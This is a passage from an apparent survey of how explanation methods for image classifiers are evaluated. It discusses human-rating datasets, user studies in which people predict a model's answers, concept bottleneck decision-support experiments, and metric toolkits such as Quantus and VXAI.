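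The correlation of 0.48 mostly reflects the choice of classifier. All 24 combinations that used ViT-B or CLIP had a faithfulness of 0.02, whatever the method, while those that used a version of ResNet-50 had between 0.11 and 0.15. ResNet-50's maps also got better ratings. Among the maps for the ordinary ResNet-50, LIME had the highest faithfulness (0.15) and the lowest rating (2.51), while FullGrad had the highest rating (3.50) and one of the lowest faithfulness scores (0.11). These differences in faithfulness are small compared with the variation between images, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2.

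This makes the weak correlation hard to interpret. People may judge explanations without regard to faithfulness, as one would expect when they can't see inside the classifier. But the measure also gives the same value to 24 different combinations, so it could hardly have correlated with anything across them.

The result for stability is clearer, but odd, because instability correlated most weakly with ratings on the questions closest to it. In the earlier version of the study, where the researchers correlated individual explanations instead of averages, instability had a correlation of −0.30 with ratings on the first question, but only 0.01 and 0.10 with ratings on the fifth and sixth, the only questions about how much an explanation changes. Maps that change easily may also look patchy, and people could dislike that without ever seeing the maps change.

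People also gave slightly lower ratings to saliency maps that were concentrated in a few pixels (a correlation of −0.29). One would expect higher ratings if people simply wanted sparse explanations, but with only 38 averages the correlation could be due to chance. The result is also not evidence about lists of concepts, because a longer list takes longer to read, while a larger heatmap doesn't.

For concept explanations, the researchers measured only how many words an explanation shared with the annotator's own description of the image. Explanations that shared more words tended to get better ratings, which the researchers interpret as a preference for explanations that match expectations. They didn't compare the ratings with the faithfulness or sparsity of concept explanations, so PASTA can't show whether people prefer shorter lists of concepts or more faithful ones.

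### Choosing and optimising explanations for approval

Two experiments address more directly whether pleasing people makes explanations less faithful. In the first, Kazmierczak and colleagues used 13 saliency methods to explain a ResNet-50 and, for each image, picked the explanation with the highest predicted rating. They picked FullGrad's explanation for nearly half the images. The average faithfulness of the chosen explanations was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all explanations.

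Faithfulness here means faithfulness correlation, which measures how closely the importance an explanation assigns to random groups of pixels matches the change in the classifier's output when those pixels are replaced. A perfect match scores 1 and no relation scores 0.

The researchers conclude that explanations can be made easier to interpret without making them less faithful. The experiment supports a narrower version of this claim. Every candidate came from a method designed to explain the classifier, so even the worst choice had some connection to what the classifier computed. Both averages are also close to zero, so by this measure the explanations had little faithfulness to lose. A useful comparison would be the average faithfulness when the most faithful explanation is picked for each image. And because the ratings were predicted, the experiment doesn't show whether people would have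 preferred the chosen explanations.

The second experiment changed the explanations themselves. RISE weights each of its random masks by the class score of the masked image. The researchers replaced this weight with

λ × (predicted rating) + (1 − λ) × (class score)

so that λ = 0 gives ordinary RISE and λ = 1 uses only the predicted rating. They published figures for two images, one that the classifier labelled "home or hotel" and one that it labelled "Renaissance".

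| λ | Home or hotel: rating | Home or hotel: faithfulness | Renaissance: rating | Renaissance: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
| 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

With λ = 1, the map for the first image highlighted invented regions and left out real ones. Its faithfulness fell by two thirds, while its predicted rating rose by 0.19 points. The invented regions aren't surprising, because at this setting the classifier affects the map only through its predicted label. Two classifiers that gave the same label for different reasons would get the same explanation, apart from random differences in the masks.

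The Renaissance image is more puzzling, because its map at λ = 1 ignored the classifier's scores just as completely, yet its faithfulness was almost the same as that of ordinary RISE. Two images aren't enough to tell whether people's expectations happened to match the parts of the building the classifier used, or whether faithfulness correlation is too noisy at such low values to distinguish an explanation of the classifier from a map of what people expect.

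The experiments support using ratings to choose among explanations that already depend on the model, at least when a separate test confirms that faithfulness hasn't dropped. They also give good reason not to train explanations on ratings alone. Ra-NEM had a similar problem because it learned to score well on deletion and insertion, but it at least had to respond to the classifier's output.

An explanation can also receive a low rating because it accurately shows a model's strange behaviour. When the researchers applied several saliency methods to CLIP models of increasing size, the predicted ratings fell as the models grew for methods that display the network's activations, but not for those that perturb the image. In one example the rating fell from 3.12 for the smallest model to 2.75 for the largest. The researchers suspect that large models store information in background regions, which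 then show up as bright spots unrelated to the object. If so, the spots make the map less pleasant to look at but reflect real activations, and hiding them to please people would conceal something about the network.

### The annotators and the pictures

PASTA has far more ratings than most studies of this kind, but they came from only 24 people, who gave an average of about 26,000 ratings each. Collecting more ratings from the same people gives a better estimate of what those people like, but it doesn't make them more representative of anyone else. All of them shared a cultural background, which Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias. This shared background also weakens the fourth question, which asked them to judge what people from other cultures would understand. The annotators had some training in deep learning and explanation methods, so their ratings may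 be more consistent but less typical than those of ordinary users.

Most of the images were everyday photographs of things like cats, buses and living rooms. Anyone can say why a picture shows a cat, so the annotators nearly always had their own explanation to compare with the one they were rating. A patient shown an explanation of a knee x-ray would not have one. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that the predicted score may not carry over to specialised fields, and that some uses will still need their own studies with people.

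The annotators also never had to use the explanations. Someone who saw the cow detector highlight grass might rate the explanation badly but still learn from it that the detector will probably miss a cow on a beach. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to ask people to predict the model's answers instead of rating its explanations.

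## Experiments on whether explanations help people predict a model

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing explanations by having people predict a model's answers. If an explanation helps people understand the model, their predictions should improve. The study tested saliency maps, but researchers have since used the same protocol for concept explanations.

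### Learning to predict a classifier

Participants study five photographs, each labelled with the classifier's answer. Some see only the answers, while others also see an explanation of each one. Everyone then predicts the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, without any explanations. They do this three times, with new photographs each time, and can look back at the ones they have studied.

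Hiding the explanations during the test prevents them from revealing the answer. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test in which participants predicted a text classifier's output while looking at each concept's contribution to the choice between classes. They could answer by checking which class the contributions favoured, without learning anything that would help with the next text.

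The usefulness score after K training photographs is

usefulness = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them)

where accuracy is how often people predict the classifier's answer, whether or not that answer is right. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference. The overall score combines the three rounds. On one task, people who had seen heatmaps from GradCAM predicted 82.5% of the answers on average, compared with 61.6% for people without explanations, so GradCAM scored 1.34.

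In the first of the three tasks, participants had to discover that a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second used leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the classifier had got wrong, so someone who named the right fox every time would predict only half of its answers.

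Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed results from the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per condition in each task. One group saw an uninformative map, which marked the visually prominent parts of the photograph and didn't depend on the classifier.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency (gradient alone) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
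| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

For huskies and wolves, GradCAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped people predict the model significantly better than no explanation did. For leaves, Saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so. None of the methods helped with the foxes. A method's usefulness depended on the task, since Saliency was among the worst for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves.

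The researchers concluded from the results with the uninformative map that a wrong explanation is worse than none. This is plausible, but differences of 5% and 6% on two tasks are small for groups of about 30 people.

### Whether deletion scores predicted usefulness

Colin and colleagues also computed a deletion score for each method on each task. The relation between deletion score and usefulness to people was weak and possibly reversed, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best scores. This is evidence that deletion does not measure what people need from an explanation.

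This is good evidence that deletion was an unreliable guide to how useful these maps were, but much weaker evidence that maps with better deletion scores were less useful. The evidence for that reversed relation comes from only six methods and two tasks, because no method helped with the foxes. On one of the two tasks, the leaves, all six methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13, which left little variation to predict.

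Two other measures predicted usefulness better. For huskies and wolves, simpler maps (those that compressed to a smaller file) tended to be more useful. Across all three tasks, maps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked similar in both classes. Every method had this problem with the foxes. Knowing that a classifier relies on a fox's ears doesn't help much without knowing which ear shape it associates with which fox. Colin and colleagues suggested that people may need to know what the classifier detects in a region as well as which regions it relies on.

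### CRAFT's user experiment

Concept explanations are meant to supply that missing information. Fel and colleagues tested two methods, CRAFT and ACE, on the same three tasks. CRAFT scored 1.53 for huskies and wolves and 1.15 for leaves, higher than any saliency map. Another group, which saw CRAFT's concepts as sets of image crops without the heatmaps that locate them in each photograph, scored 1.38 and 1.12, so most of the benefit came from the crops.

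CRAFT didn't help with the foxes. Its score was 0.87, and ACE's was 0.78. By the last round, people trained with CRAFT correctly predicted 49.4% of the classifier's answers, about chance, while people without explanations predicted 58.8%. This counts against the idea that saliency maps failed on the foxes only because they didn't show what the classifier detected. Perhaps CRAFT's concepts for the two foxes also looked too similar.

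The paper's figures for saliency maps and for no explanation come from the earlier study, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to CRAFT or GradCAM. CRAFT's advantage on huskies and wolves is probably too large for this to matter, since people trained with it predicted 94% of the model's answers. On the leaves, CRAFT's lead of 1.15 to 1.13 is negligible.

The paper provides no evidence on whether a better deletion score makes a concept explanation more useful. Sobol indices did better than the older sensitivity score on the deletion metric, but Fel and colleagues didn't show participants the same concepts ranked by each method.

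### A second test of CRAFT

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 465 people to test their own method, and got very different results for CRAFT. Their method finds a few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then looks for a region of the photograph that switches a feature off when blurred. They replaced the leaf photographs, which were no longer available, with photographs of otters and beavers.

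| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Otters and beavers | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's score for huskies and wolves fell from 1.53 to 0.89. A likely reason is that Geng and colleagues showed every method's concepts as boxes drawn on the photograph. Using the same format for every method is a sensible control, but it removed the crops and heatmaps that CRAFT's original participants had found very helpful. A usefulness score therefore depends on the presentation as well as the method.

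The tasks also differed in difficulty. Without explanations, people correctly predicted 86% of the model's answers about foxes, compared with 60% in the 2022 study. For otters and beavers they predicted 89%, so the highest possible score was 1.12. VisionLogic scored close to this maximum and did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.16).

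VisionLogic uses a kind of deletion test, accepting a region only if removing it affects the model's internal features. Its success with huskies and wolves is consistent with the view that more faithful explanations help people more, but Geng and colleagues would have had to test the method with and without the removal step to confirm this.

Poché and colleagues reduce the high cost of experiments like these by using a language model as the participant. The model is given examples with concept explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new examples without explanations. This makes it practical to compare many methods, but a language model may be able to use a long list of concepts that would confuse a person.

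### Ratings, tasks and metrics on the same maps

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) revisited the question about metrics in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. They gave 166 people, mostly computing graduates, maps from GradCAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants looked at three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the classifier got that class right. They then judged which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

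| Measure | GradCAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong judgements about photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

The three kinds of evidence gave different results. People were about equally satisfied with all three maps and trusted them equally. GradCAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than the other two, and to fewer wrong judgements than LIME. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical metrics, including deletion. The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether even GradCAM was better than no map.

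Deletion was more closely related to the accuracy of people's estimates when Kares and colleagues compared classes within each method. People who used Guided Backpropagation or LIME made more accurate estimates for classes whose maps had a lower deletion area. For Guided Backpropagation, a deletion area 0.1 lower was associated with an estimate about 4 points closer to the truth. There was no significant relation for GradCAM.

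This is some support for deletion, but the statistics probably overstate it. Each group saw the same 12 classes, and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not for other differences between classes. Some classes may be easier to judge and also happen to have lower deletion areas.

Kares and colleagues also report that, surprisingly, people who used Guided Backpropagation or LIME made worse estimates when the maps were more concise. The researchers may have read their sparseness measure backwards. They treated low values as concise, but the software library they used normally gives high values to concentrated maps, as the Gini index does. Their entropy-based measure of conciseness ranked the three methods in the opposite order, which also suggests a mix-up. If so, people in these two groups made better estimates when the maps were more concise.

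### Locating and naming what a model detects

Someone who can't tell what a concept refers to will struggle to use it in a prediction. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether people can tell what concepts refer to. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features, which serve as concepts here, from six vision models. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and the other four were foundation models, trained on very large image collections for general use.

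For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heatmaps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that activated it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others described it in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The location score is 100 for a click on the most active spot and 50 for a click on a spot with average activity. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were. The analysis covered 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

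| Model | Location score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, labelled photographs (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled photographs. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although DINOv2 had the lowest scores for location and agreement. Asking people whether they understand a concept is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they do.

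Both scores tended to be higher for models whose features had more concentrated heatmaps. Across the six models, concentration, which is sparsity over pixels rather than concepts, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the location score and 0.82 with agreement between descriptions. Part of the correlation with location may come from the method, because the researchers used the same kind of heatmap to measure concentration and to score the clicks. This problem doesn't affect the correlation with agreement.

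The study also found a flaw in an older test, in which people choose which of two new photographs activates a feature. The researchers replaced the informative examples with photographs that revealed almost nothing about the feature. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for one model and 54% for another, probably because they could rule out the less likely photograph. When the researchers measured each model's results against its own baseline, the ranking of the two models reversed. Deletion scores need to be compared with those of a random ranking for much the same reason.

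### Making decisions with a concept bottleneck

Experiments on bottleneck models have mostly tested whether the model helps people make correct decisions, rather than whether people can predict its output. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) points out that a person can identify a bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will misidentify it.

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 705 people in total. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and the other judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. The models used only six concepts each, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds, and were right on 80% of the items shown.

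| Help from the model | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

People who saw concepts did significantly better than people without help, but not significantly better than people who saw only the label. For sparrows, the difference became significant when the researchers left out the 35% of participants who could edit the concepts but never did. The rest were right 86% of the time. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that these people may have been more motivated to begin with, though leaving out the same kind of participant made no difference for emails.

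When the model was wrong, concepts had different effects for emails and sparrows. For emails, people who saw concepts they couldn't edit were right 68% of the time in these cases, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. For sparrows, the published averages imply that people who saw such concepts were right about half the time, compared with about 70% for people with no help. The second difference wasn't significant, but it is a reason to check whether concepts make people too willing to accept a model's mistakes.

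The sparrow experiment also took place under favourable conditions. The researchers chose photographs in which all six concepts were visible and checked the labels by hand. Many bottleneck models have far more concepts, which are also much less reliable.

An earlier study also had mixed results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a bottleneck model. Players who saw the model's concepts agreed with it more often and chose better moves. With the more accurate of two models, the share of good moves rose from 84.6% to 91.0%. But each group had only about 13 people, and editing the concepts brought no significant improvement.

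In the same study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions with a model that was right on 70% of the images. They agreed with the model's diagnosis 82% of the time when they left its concepts alone, and with its original diagnosis 66% of the time when they edited the concepts. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that editing helps people trust a model to the right degree. But the participants may have edited the concepts because they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

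### Whether usefulness should validate a metric

These experiments bear on a dispute about what a good score means. One side argues that explanations exist to help people, so a score unrelated to how well people perform does not measure an explanation's quality. Colin and colleagues concluded in 2022 that faithfulness metrics might no longer be suited to moving the field forward. The weak correlation they found between deletion and usefulness supports this view. Kares and colleagues also found that the method with the best deletion score was not the one that helped people most, but their comparison of classes within each method is evidence against this view.

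The other side holds that faithfulness is a separate requirement, because a false explanation can persuade people. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes an experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps to judge whether a network relied more on a picture or on a caption written on it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The unfounded confidence in DINOv2's features is further evidence that people can't easily tell when they have misunderstood a model. The bottleneck studies are weaker evidence for this side, because people who accept a wrong diagnosis may have seen an accurate account of how the model reached it.

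A usefulness test can also miss a false explanation. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" whenever it detects snow, and all the snowy photographs in the experiment, and only the snowy photographs, contain pine trees. An explanation that wrongly names the trees would let people predict every label, but it would mislead them about a photograph of a husky in snow without trees. A deletion test could reveal the mistake, since removing the trees would not change the classifier's output.

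Conversely, Kumar and Ahuja's perfect explanation was completely faithful but taught the reader nothing. A faithfulness metric could therefore be sound and still correlate poorly with usefulness. The second side is right that usefulness shouldn't decide whether such a metric is valid, but a good deletion score is also no evidence that an explanation will help anyone, as the first side argues.

The weak correlation from 2022 could mean that deletion measured faithfulness badly, as its dependence on the removal rule suggests, or that it measured faithfulness well but people couldn't understand the maps. An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing all participants the same concepts in the same format, but with falsified importances for some participants. A sound metric should give the falsified importances a worse score, and people who can use the explanations should predict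 the model less well when they see them. Neither CRAFT's experiment nor the bottleneck studies included such a comparison, so the evidence on whether deletion scores predict usefulness still comes from saliency maps.

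## Why most papers show examples instead of scores

Researchers who introduce an explanation method often show explanations of a few photographs and let readers judge whether the concepts look reasonable, without testing whether the explanations are faithful or useful. How common this is depends on which papers one counts.

### How many papers report scores

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for papers with words such as "explain" or "interpret" in their titles. They found 312 that introduced an explanation method and read the main text of each, but not the appendices. Of these, 58% evaluated their explanations quantitatively, 33% offered only examples, and 22% included a user study.

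Most papers in this sample reported scores, but not necessarily for faithfulness. A paper also counted as quantitative if it measured the size of its explanations or how well they matched what people expect. Seventy-three papers measured only one property, often how well the explanations matched expectations.

In their 2025 survey, Kazmierczak and colleagues ran what they call a similar analysis of newer research, covering 122 papers published up to January 2025 that combine explanations with large pretrained vision models such as CLIP. Only 36% of the proposed methods came with quantitative results.

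Kazmierczak and colleagues single out concept bottleneck models in their survey. They report that many of the roughly 30 studies of these models in the corpus rely on examples, mainly because evaluation is difficult. They mention three exceptions. Two used deletion scores, including their own CLIP-QDA, and one used a sparsity score. These are only illustrations, since the corpus also includes VLG-CBM, which compared models at a fixed number of concepts.

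The drop from 58% to 36% is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that researchers became less careful. About 30 papers in the newer corpus explain predictions with step-by-step reasoning in words, a format that barely existed before 2021 and is hard to score. The survey's main text also doesn't define what counted as a quantitative result or state how many papers the 36% refers to.

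Neither count gives a percentage for concept explanations, because Nauta and colleagues grouped concepts with prototypes (representative examples) and Kazmierczak and colleagues give no separate figure for bottleneck models. It is also unclear how to count a bottleneck paper that reports only accuracy. Nauta and colleagues excluded the accuracy of the model being explained, but they listed accuracy as a quantitative test for models that serve as their own explanation, as bottlenecks do.

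In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer yes-or-no questions about 617 explanation papers from three machine learning conferences held between 2023 and 2025. On average across the conferences, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed to include a user study. About 31% were mainly about concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders.

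The 56% can't be compared directly with the other two figures. It covers only faithfulness, so the share of papers with any kind of score could be higher. It also reflects the papers' claims, whether or not their tests were sound. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages could be off by several points.

Among papers from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference, that were analyzed with the same language model, 62% claimed a faithfulness test and 19% a user study. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of only 26 papers, in which case 19% is five papers. This is still some evidence that faithfulness tests are now common in computer vision, and that the low 36% figure may be specific to methods built on large pretrained models.

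### Why researchers rely on examples

Explanations are harder to score than classifications because test photographs come with correct labels but not correct explanations. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives this as one reason why researchers often resort to judging explanations by eye. If a bottleneck reports that "sofa" contributed 0.1 to "cat", we can check the arithmetic, but we have no reference answer for what in the photograph raised the sofa score.

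Researchers can avoid this problem by constructing images for which they know what evidence a model should use. The BAM dataset, for example, combines objects from one photograph collection with scenes from another, and labels the images by object or by scene. A classifier that has learned the scene labels should rely on the background. But such datasets are rare. Le, Nauta and colleagues, in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI* (2023), examined 17 software toolkits for evaluating explanations and found datasets with known explanations in only five. BAM was the only one for image classification. Researchers using such a dataset still have to confirm that the model learned the intended reasoning, for example by checking that its accuracy is nearly perfect.

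Checking whether named concepts are present requires concept labels for each image. The bird photographs have them, which is why they appear in so many studies. The label-free bottleneck for ImageNet has 4,505 concepts, so labelling the 50,000 validation images would take about 225 million yes-or-no judgments. In their inventory of evaluation methods, Kazmierczak and colleagues list three designed only for concept explanations, all of which need correct answers to compare against. They list deletion and sparseness as needing no such answers and applying to every format. The shortage of labels therefore explains why few researchers check concept names, but not why so few run a deletion test.

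The variety of formats makes comparisons harder. For a photograph of a woodpecker, one method might produce a bar chart of concepts, another a heatmap, and a third the sentence "It has a red head, so it is probably a woodpecker." Researchers can score the sentence by its similarity to a human-written explanation, but they can't score the heatmap that way. A deletion test needs a ranking, which the sentence doesn't provide. To compare all three, researchers may find it easiest to print them side by side.

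User studies can compare formats, but they are expensive, and an experiment like that of Colin and colleagues takes hundreds of participants. After a small change to a method, a researcher would need new participants for a user study but could rerun an automated test overnight. Domain experts are even harder to recruit. According to Nauta and colleagues, 23% of the user studies involved them, or about 16 of the 312 papers. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) cites an earlier review in which 97% of papers said that explanations serve users, though most had not tested this with any users. The expense is a good reason to delay a user study, but it doesn't justify leaving out automated scores.

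Some researchers also believe that a model with named concepts needs no further test. Nauta and colleagues found papers that skipped quantitative evaluation because their authors considered the model inherently interpretable. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in a survey of 43 researchers and practitioners. Nine had used only inherently interpretable models, and none of them had checked their explanations with a quantitative metric, compared with 35% of the other 34.

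Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that such models are faithful by construction, so there is less to check. In a linear bottleneck, however, this is true only of the step from concepts to label. For bottlenecks built on CLIP, Kazmierczak and colleagues call it an open question whether the concept scores correspond to anything visible in the image or only reflect associations from CLIP's training.

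The reviews don't measure how much each of these causes matters. The closest thing to direct evidence is that 44% of the 34 respondents who had used explanation methods on other models said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. This suggests many people would use scores if they knew which ones to trust.

### What examples can and cannot show

One example can be enough to expose a fault. If the explanation for "wolf" includes snow, a reader can immediately suspect that the model relies on the background and test this with a photograph of a wolf on grass. CRAFT's explanation of the astronaut labelled "shovel" was useful in the same way because it identified dirt and ski pants, which an average deletion score over thousands of images would not have revealed.

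Examples are much weaker evidence than scores that a method works, because the authors choose them. Suppose a method's explanations look sensible for only one photograph in five. Among 50 test photographs, about ten would have sensible-looking explanations, enough to fill a figure with five. If the authors picked five photographs at random, the chance that all five explanations would look sensible would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

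Nauta and colleagues describe published examples as "potentially cherry-picked", but they don't estimate how often researchers choose favourable ones. Choosing examples at random would be an easy fix, though a small sample would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If 20 randomly chosen explanations all looked sensible, up to about 14% of the method's explanations could still be absurd (at 95% confidence).

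Even with random examples, a reader can judge only whether an explanation looks right. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can mislead. If an explanation of "cat" lists pointy ears, the model may have used the ears, or it may have used a sofa in the image and the explanation is unfaithful. If the explanation lists the sofa, either the model relied on poor evidence or the model is good and the explanation is wrong. In both cases, the reader can't tell which is true by looking at the explanation.

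Nauta and colleagues cite research that found some saliency maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using the classifier. People could easily mistake the highlighted outline of an object for the classifier's evidence. Lists of concepts have the same weakness. A language model asked to describe a cat would probably mention pointy ears and whiskers, and readers would find that list convincing even though it contains no information about any classifier.

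People's ratings of the same explanation can also vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, according to studies cited by Dembinsky and colleagues. And developers judging their own methods may see what they hope to see.

### Toolkits and frameworks

Hedström and colleagues created Quantus, a free software library, to make it easier to replace visual inspection with measurements. It groups its metrics into six categories: faithfulness, robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation, and axiomatic tests, which check that an explanation has certain mathematical properties. When their paper appeared, Quantus had 27 metrics in these categories, while none of the three other libraries they compared it with had more than two. Its project page now advertises more than 35. Other papers use the same categories, including *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanations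 for models that combine several types of data, such as images and text.

It is less clear how well Quantus handles concept explanations. Hedström and colleagues say that its first versions focused mainly on methods that assign an importance to each input feature, such as a pixel. Le and colleagues found that it also supported prototypes, a category in which Nauta and colleagues include concepts. But Dembinsky and colleagues list it as limited to feature attribution. A researcher could treat a bottleneck's concept scores as the input features and its final layer as the model, then run some of the faithfulness metrics on the contributions. For a linear bottleneck, though, this would test only the final layer, where the contributions are already exact.

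Le and colleagues found the same emphasis in the 17 toolkits, 13 of which supported only feature importances, heatmaps or both. None had a metric for whether the features in an explanation have a clear meaning to people, which is the main attraction of concepts. Researchers had already invented such tests, as Nauta and colleagues had found 24 papers that measured how consistently a feature represents a human-understandable concept. Le and colleagues also found that results from different toolkits weren't comparable, so naming the metric isn't enough without also naming the software and its settings.

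VXAI, the framework behind DFKI's online catalogue, explicitly covers concept explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues searched the literature up to January 2025 for automated metrics and sorted the metrics they found in 362 sources into 41 groups. For each group, they recorded which types of explanation researchers had used its metrics for and which others the metrics could plausibly suit.

| Type of explanation | Groups already used | Including plausible uses |
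|---|---|---|
| Feature attributions, such as saliency maps | 25 | 25 |
| Examples, such as counterfactuals | 15 | 25 |
| Simple models that imitate the original | 11 | 21 |
| Concept explanations | 6 | 22 |
| Explanations in natural language | 2 | 17 |

The six groups for concept explanations include deletion-style tests and comparisons with a known correct explanation. The other 16 groups are suggestions that still need testing. For instance, several measure whether an explanation stays the same after a small change to the image, which would be useful to know for a list of concepts.

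The table probably understates what researchers have done with concepts. Dembinsky and colleagues mark explanation size as only plausibly applicable to concepts, although Srivastava and colleagues had published a measure of it, the number of effective concepts, in 2024. Researchers often introduce a metric in a paper about a new method, and Dembinsky and colleagues acknowledge that this makes metrics hard to find by searching titles and abstracts.

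VXAI catalogues metrics but doesn't set a standard. Dembinsky and colleagues didn't test the metrics against each other, and they note that few come with a threshold for a good score. They recommend using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with a random baseline. This is sensible advice for concept explanations, given how much the removal rule and the choice of classifier can affect a deletion score.

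Having more metrics also makes it easier for authors to pick a favourable one. In the experiment by Kares and colleagues, Guided Backpropagation had the best deletion score and GradCAM the best insertion score, so a supporter of either method could have declared it the winner by reporting only one score. Authors could prevent this by choosing the metrics and their settings before seeing any results, just as they could make printed examples more trustworthy by choosing photographs at random.
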